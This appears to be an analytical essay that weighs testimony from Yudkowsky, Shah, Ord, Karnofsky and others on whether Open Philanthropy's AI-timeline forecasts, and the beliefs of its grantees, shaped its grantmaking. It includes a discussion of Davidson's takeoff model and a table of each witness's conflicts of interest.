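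His first-hand evidence is what Open Philanthropy staff told him about MIRI's chances of a grant. He took their comments to mean that MIRI should make its case with Cotra's and Carlsmith's premises in mind. An applicant who hears that has an obvious reason to present its work differently, whatever the staff intended.

Shah remembered the opposite from his doctorate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy funded. He asked someone at Open Philanthropy what they believed about some question, and they refused to answer because they did not want grantees to fit their views to the funder's. He found this frustrating and argued that the centre's researchers were opinionated enough to hear the funder's views without adopting them. Both memories can be accurate, since different staff may have treated an applicant and an existing grantee differently. Shah also conceded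 that researchers might have conformed anyway. Once Cotra and Karnofsky had published their dates, grantees could read them even if staff would not discuss their views in conversation.

Yudkowsky's other example was a group of "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. He said that a funder had hired such a group and that it gave AI a 1% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. A commenter checked what seemed to be the source and found that the group had given at least 5%. The commenter also pointed out that pleasing Open Philanthropy would have required predicting earlier dates. In 2022 the superforecasters had expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra's 2020 report had predicted runs of $1 billion by 2025. The commenter's best guess at Open Philanthropy's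 view on the olympiad was 8%, the figure its adviser Paul Christiano had given. Yudkowsky himself had given 16%.

Yudkowsky suggested that the forecasters had sensed that Open Philanthropy wanted outsiders even more sceptical than it was. Open Philanthropy had run a contest for essays challenging its views on AI, and by his account all the prize money went to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk. The commenter answered that one could just as easily predict the reverse, since more alarmed forecasters would have made Open Philanthropy look moderate. Because the theory could explain either result, the forecasts do little to support it. Yudkowsky accepted that he should give more weight to the possibility that the forecasters were honestly wrong. The forecasts and the contest also came after 2021, so they are weak evidence about the earlier grantees.

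A better test is whether funded researchers had adopted the funder's dates. Toby Ord offered some limited evidence in the forum discussion. In 2017 he asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had received Open Philanthropy money the year before, to draw their probabilities for when human-level AI would arrive, without seeing one another's curves. The eight median dates, including his own, were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. Six fell within twenty years, and the middle date was 2034, about 26 years earlier than Karnofsky's median.

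So most of those asked at one grantee had not adopted the funder's long timelines. But this is only one institute, and its researchers had thought about the subject for years before the grant, so they were perhaps the least likely to conform. Their dates are also evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that Oxford's effective altruists had long timelines, though the institute's researchers did not control Open Philanthropy's money. Yudkowsky had named William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, as an example of the Oxford outlook. MacAskill thought he had been wrong about timelines then and asked people not to treat him as typical.

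The claim could also apply to Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky thought its staff were earnest but had not managed to keep their beliefs free of what "plays well with our funders and friends". But their friends would probably have pushed them toward shorter timelines. Karnofsky's 2016 estimate relied on three friends in machine learning, and MacAskill recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff expected AI in ten to twenty years. The worry is more reasonable for beliefs about how dangerous AI is, because some of those friends worked at AI companies and had reasons to believe that their work could go well.

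### Short timelines that the public did not see

MacAskill's memory fits an anonymous account of a confidential talk in 2018. The talk's hosts were about two people whom Open Philanthropy worked closely with or treated as senior advisers on AI. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted that the audience keep this private. They feared that speaking openly would lead other people to conclude that AI was important to get into, but not that it was dangerous. The commenter who described the talk thought this secrecy had affected what Open Philanthropy signalled in public.

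If the account is right, advisers who privately expected AI soon could have steered grants towards early scenarios, which would support Shlegeris's defence of the funder. But outsiders would have seen later dates for AI than some of the best-connected people believed, which is close to Yudkowsky's complaint against it. The advisers' motive would have been fear of a race rather than a wish to look respectable, but a reader in 2018 would have been equally misinformed either way. Nobody has named the speakers or said whether Open Philanthropy's staff agreed with them.

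A model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, is better documented. It builds on Cotra's method, as *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* explains. Davidson added two feedback loops. Impressive AI systems attract investment, which pays for larger training runs, and AI begins to speed up AI research. Shah thought Cotra's dates had been too late mainly because she left out this acceleration of research, and he described Davidson's timelines as significantly shorter than hers.

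Davidson's report came out in January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT, according to *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*. Someone who had helped build the model argued against the cynical view that Open Philanthropy had held the report back until short timelines became respectable, saying that the basic argument was in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, collecting comments and checking the results, and an almost final version existed well before ChatGPT. Shah also doubted that a slow bureaucracy could have noticed the change in mood, reversed its policy and prepared a long report within two months.

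This makes suppression unlikely, but it does not satisfy Yudkowsky's test of what Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind before ChatGPT. At the end of 2021, a reader could find Cotra's long report, with a median about thirty years away, and another Open Philanthropy report that, by Shah's account, gave significantly later dates. The model with earlier dates was in a private spreadsheet. The draft dates from December 2021, so it cannot explain grants from 2015 to 2021, but it is evidence that Open Philanthropy paid for research that could overturn its own forecast.

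### Bad predictions and good decisions

Karnofsky now gives transformative AI a better than even chance of arriving by about 2031. He accepted that his old dates might count as bad timelines, depending on how foreseeable the change was, but denied that this would make the grants bad. He compared himself to a trader who has to decide whether to buy or sell a share, and how to hedge against losses, without working out the probability of every future price. He thought people often make good decisions from mediocre predictions and bad decisions from excellent ones.

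Karnofsky is right about some decisions. In 2021 he could sympathise with anyone who put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 between 10% and 50%. Suppose a grant aimed at early AI does 20 units of good if AI arrives by 2036 and none otherwise, while a general grant does 1 unit whenever AI arrives. The first grant is better if the chance of AI by 2036 is above 5%, so funders at either end of his range should choose it, and further forecasting would be a waste of time.

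If the first grant does only 4 units of good, it is better than the general grant, which does 1, only if the chance of transformative AI within twenty years is above 25%. A funder who puts the chance at 10% will choose the general grant. If the evidence supported 50%, the first grant was worth 2 units, and the funder lost half the available value because of a poor forecast. So Karnofsky's distinction protects a decision only if it would have been the same across the range of reasonable forecasts. Funding some AI safety work was such a decision. Deciding how fast to spend, and whether to train new researchers or pay experienced ones to change subject, probably was not.

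As his main example, Karnofsky recalled that many people with the shortest timelines wanted Open Philanthropy to spend more aggressively on alignment research and put less effort into policy. He thinks this would often have been worse, and so would "pushing on a string", his phrase for handing out money faster than the field could use it. He said he would not want more of that attitude even if AI were a year away.

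The disagreement over policy involved a lot of money. CSET received about $102 million, and moving half of that to technical research and training would have nearly doubled the $56 million they received. Karnofsky did not explain how he knows that the result would have been worse. MIRI has since moved from research towards public communication, so at least one group with short timelines came to see research as too narrow. But it did so after ChatGPT had changed what the public would listen to, so the move does not show that a think tank was a better use of the money in 2019.

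Some people in the discussion also denied that the predictions had failed. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, noted that Cotra's definition requires AI able to raise the world economy's growth to 20–30% a year. His own median for such AI was around 2045, so he still found Cotra's median of 2050 reasonable. Someone who agrees with Barnett can accept Cotra's median and still ask whether the grants prepared for the chance that she was wrong.

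### What the testimony is worth

Nearly everyone who gave evidence had a stake in the answer:

| Witness | Connection to the funder | Record from the time that he cited |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Founded MIRI, which received $14.6 million from a funder that doubted its research | Cotra's and Carlsmith's reports |
| Shlegeris | Leads Redwood Research, which received $9.42 million in 2021 | Karnofsky's 2016 forecast |
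| Shah | Took his doctorate at a centre it funded | Davidson's report, published in 2023 |
| Karnofsky | Ran its work on AI risk | His 2021 post on timelines |
| Ord | Worked at an institute it funded | Eight dates from 2017 |

Karnofsky has the most to defend, because he is describing his own decisions. He has also disclosed that his wife, Daniela Amodei, owns significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI. That matters more for what he says about AI companies than for what he remembers of planning exercises. Yudkowsky had spent years arguing that Open Philanthropy was wrong, and described himself as an outsider who had largely stopped engaging with it. But he published his accusation where those he accused could reply.

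Statements that hurt the speaker's own case deserve more trust. Shah defended the grants but conceded the thirty-year median, and Karnofsky conceded that his timelines may have been bad. Both admissions support Yudkowsky's account of what the organisation believed. Those who deny that these beliefs controlled the grants rely much more on memory, and most of them would look better today if they had been preparing for early AI all along.

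There should be notes from Karnofsky's exercises. If the staff wrote down in 2018 what they would do with five years left, and then recommended those projects, he would have a strong answer to the charge that they funded the wrong mix. A list that nobody acted on would support the critics, even though everything he said was true. It would also help to see the proposals that staff turned down, with their reasons, and the private case for each large grant. The case for CSET is especially important, because whether most of the money went to work that could produce results quickly depends on that grant alone.

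A search of the public list of grants can miss work that Open Philanthropy funded. One commenter searched it for the name of Jacob Steinhardt, the adviser, and concluded that Open Philanthropy had not paid for a set of AI forecasts Steinhardt had commissioned. Steinhardt replied that it had, and guessed that the search failed because the money went directly to the forecasting company.

Answering Yudkowsky's question about power requires dated forecasts from the people who could recommend grants, like the curves Ord kept from 2017. Another commenter wished that people with secret beliefs would publish a hash of them, which is a short code computed from a text without revealing its contents. Once the text is released, anyone can recompute the code to check that the text hasn't changed. No one seems to have done this for the 2018 talk, so claims about its date and contents rely on one person's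 memory.

Testing whether grantees conformed would require comparing what researchers wrote about timelines before and after they were funded, and comparing them with similar applicants who received no grant. Open Philanthropy's files could identify those applicants, but couldn't show what they would have written if they had never hoped for a grant.
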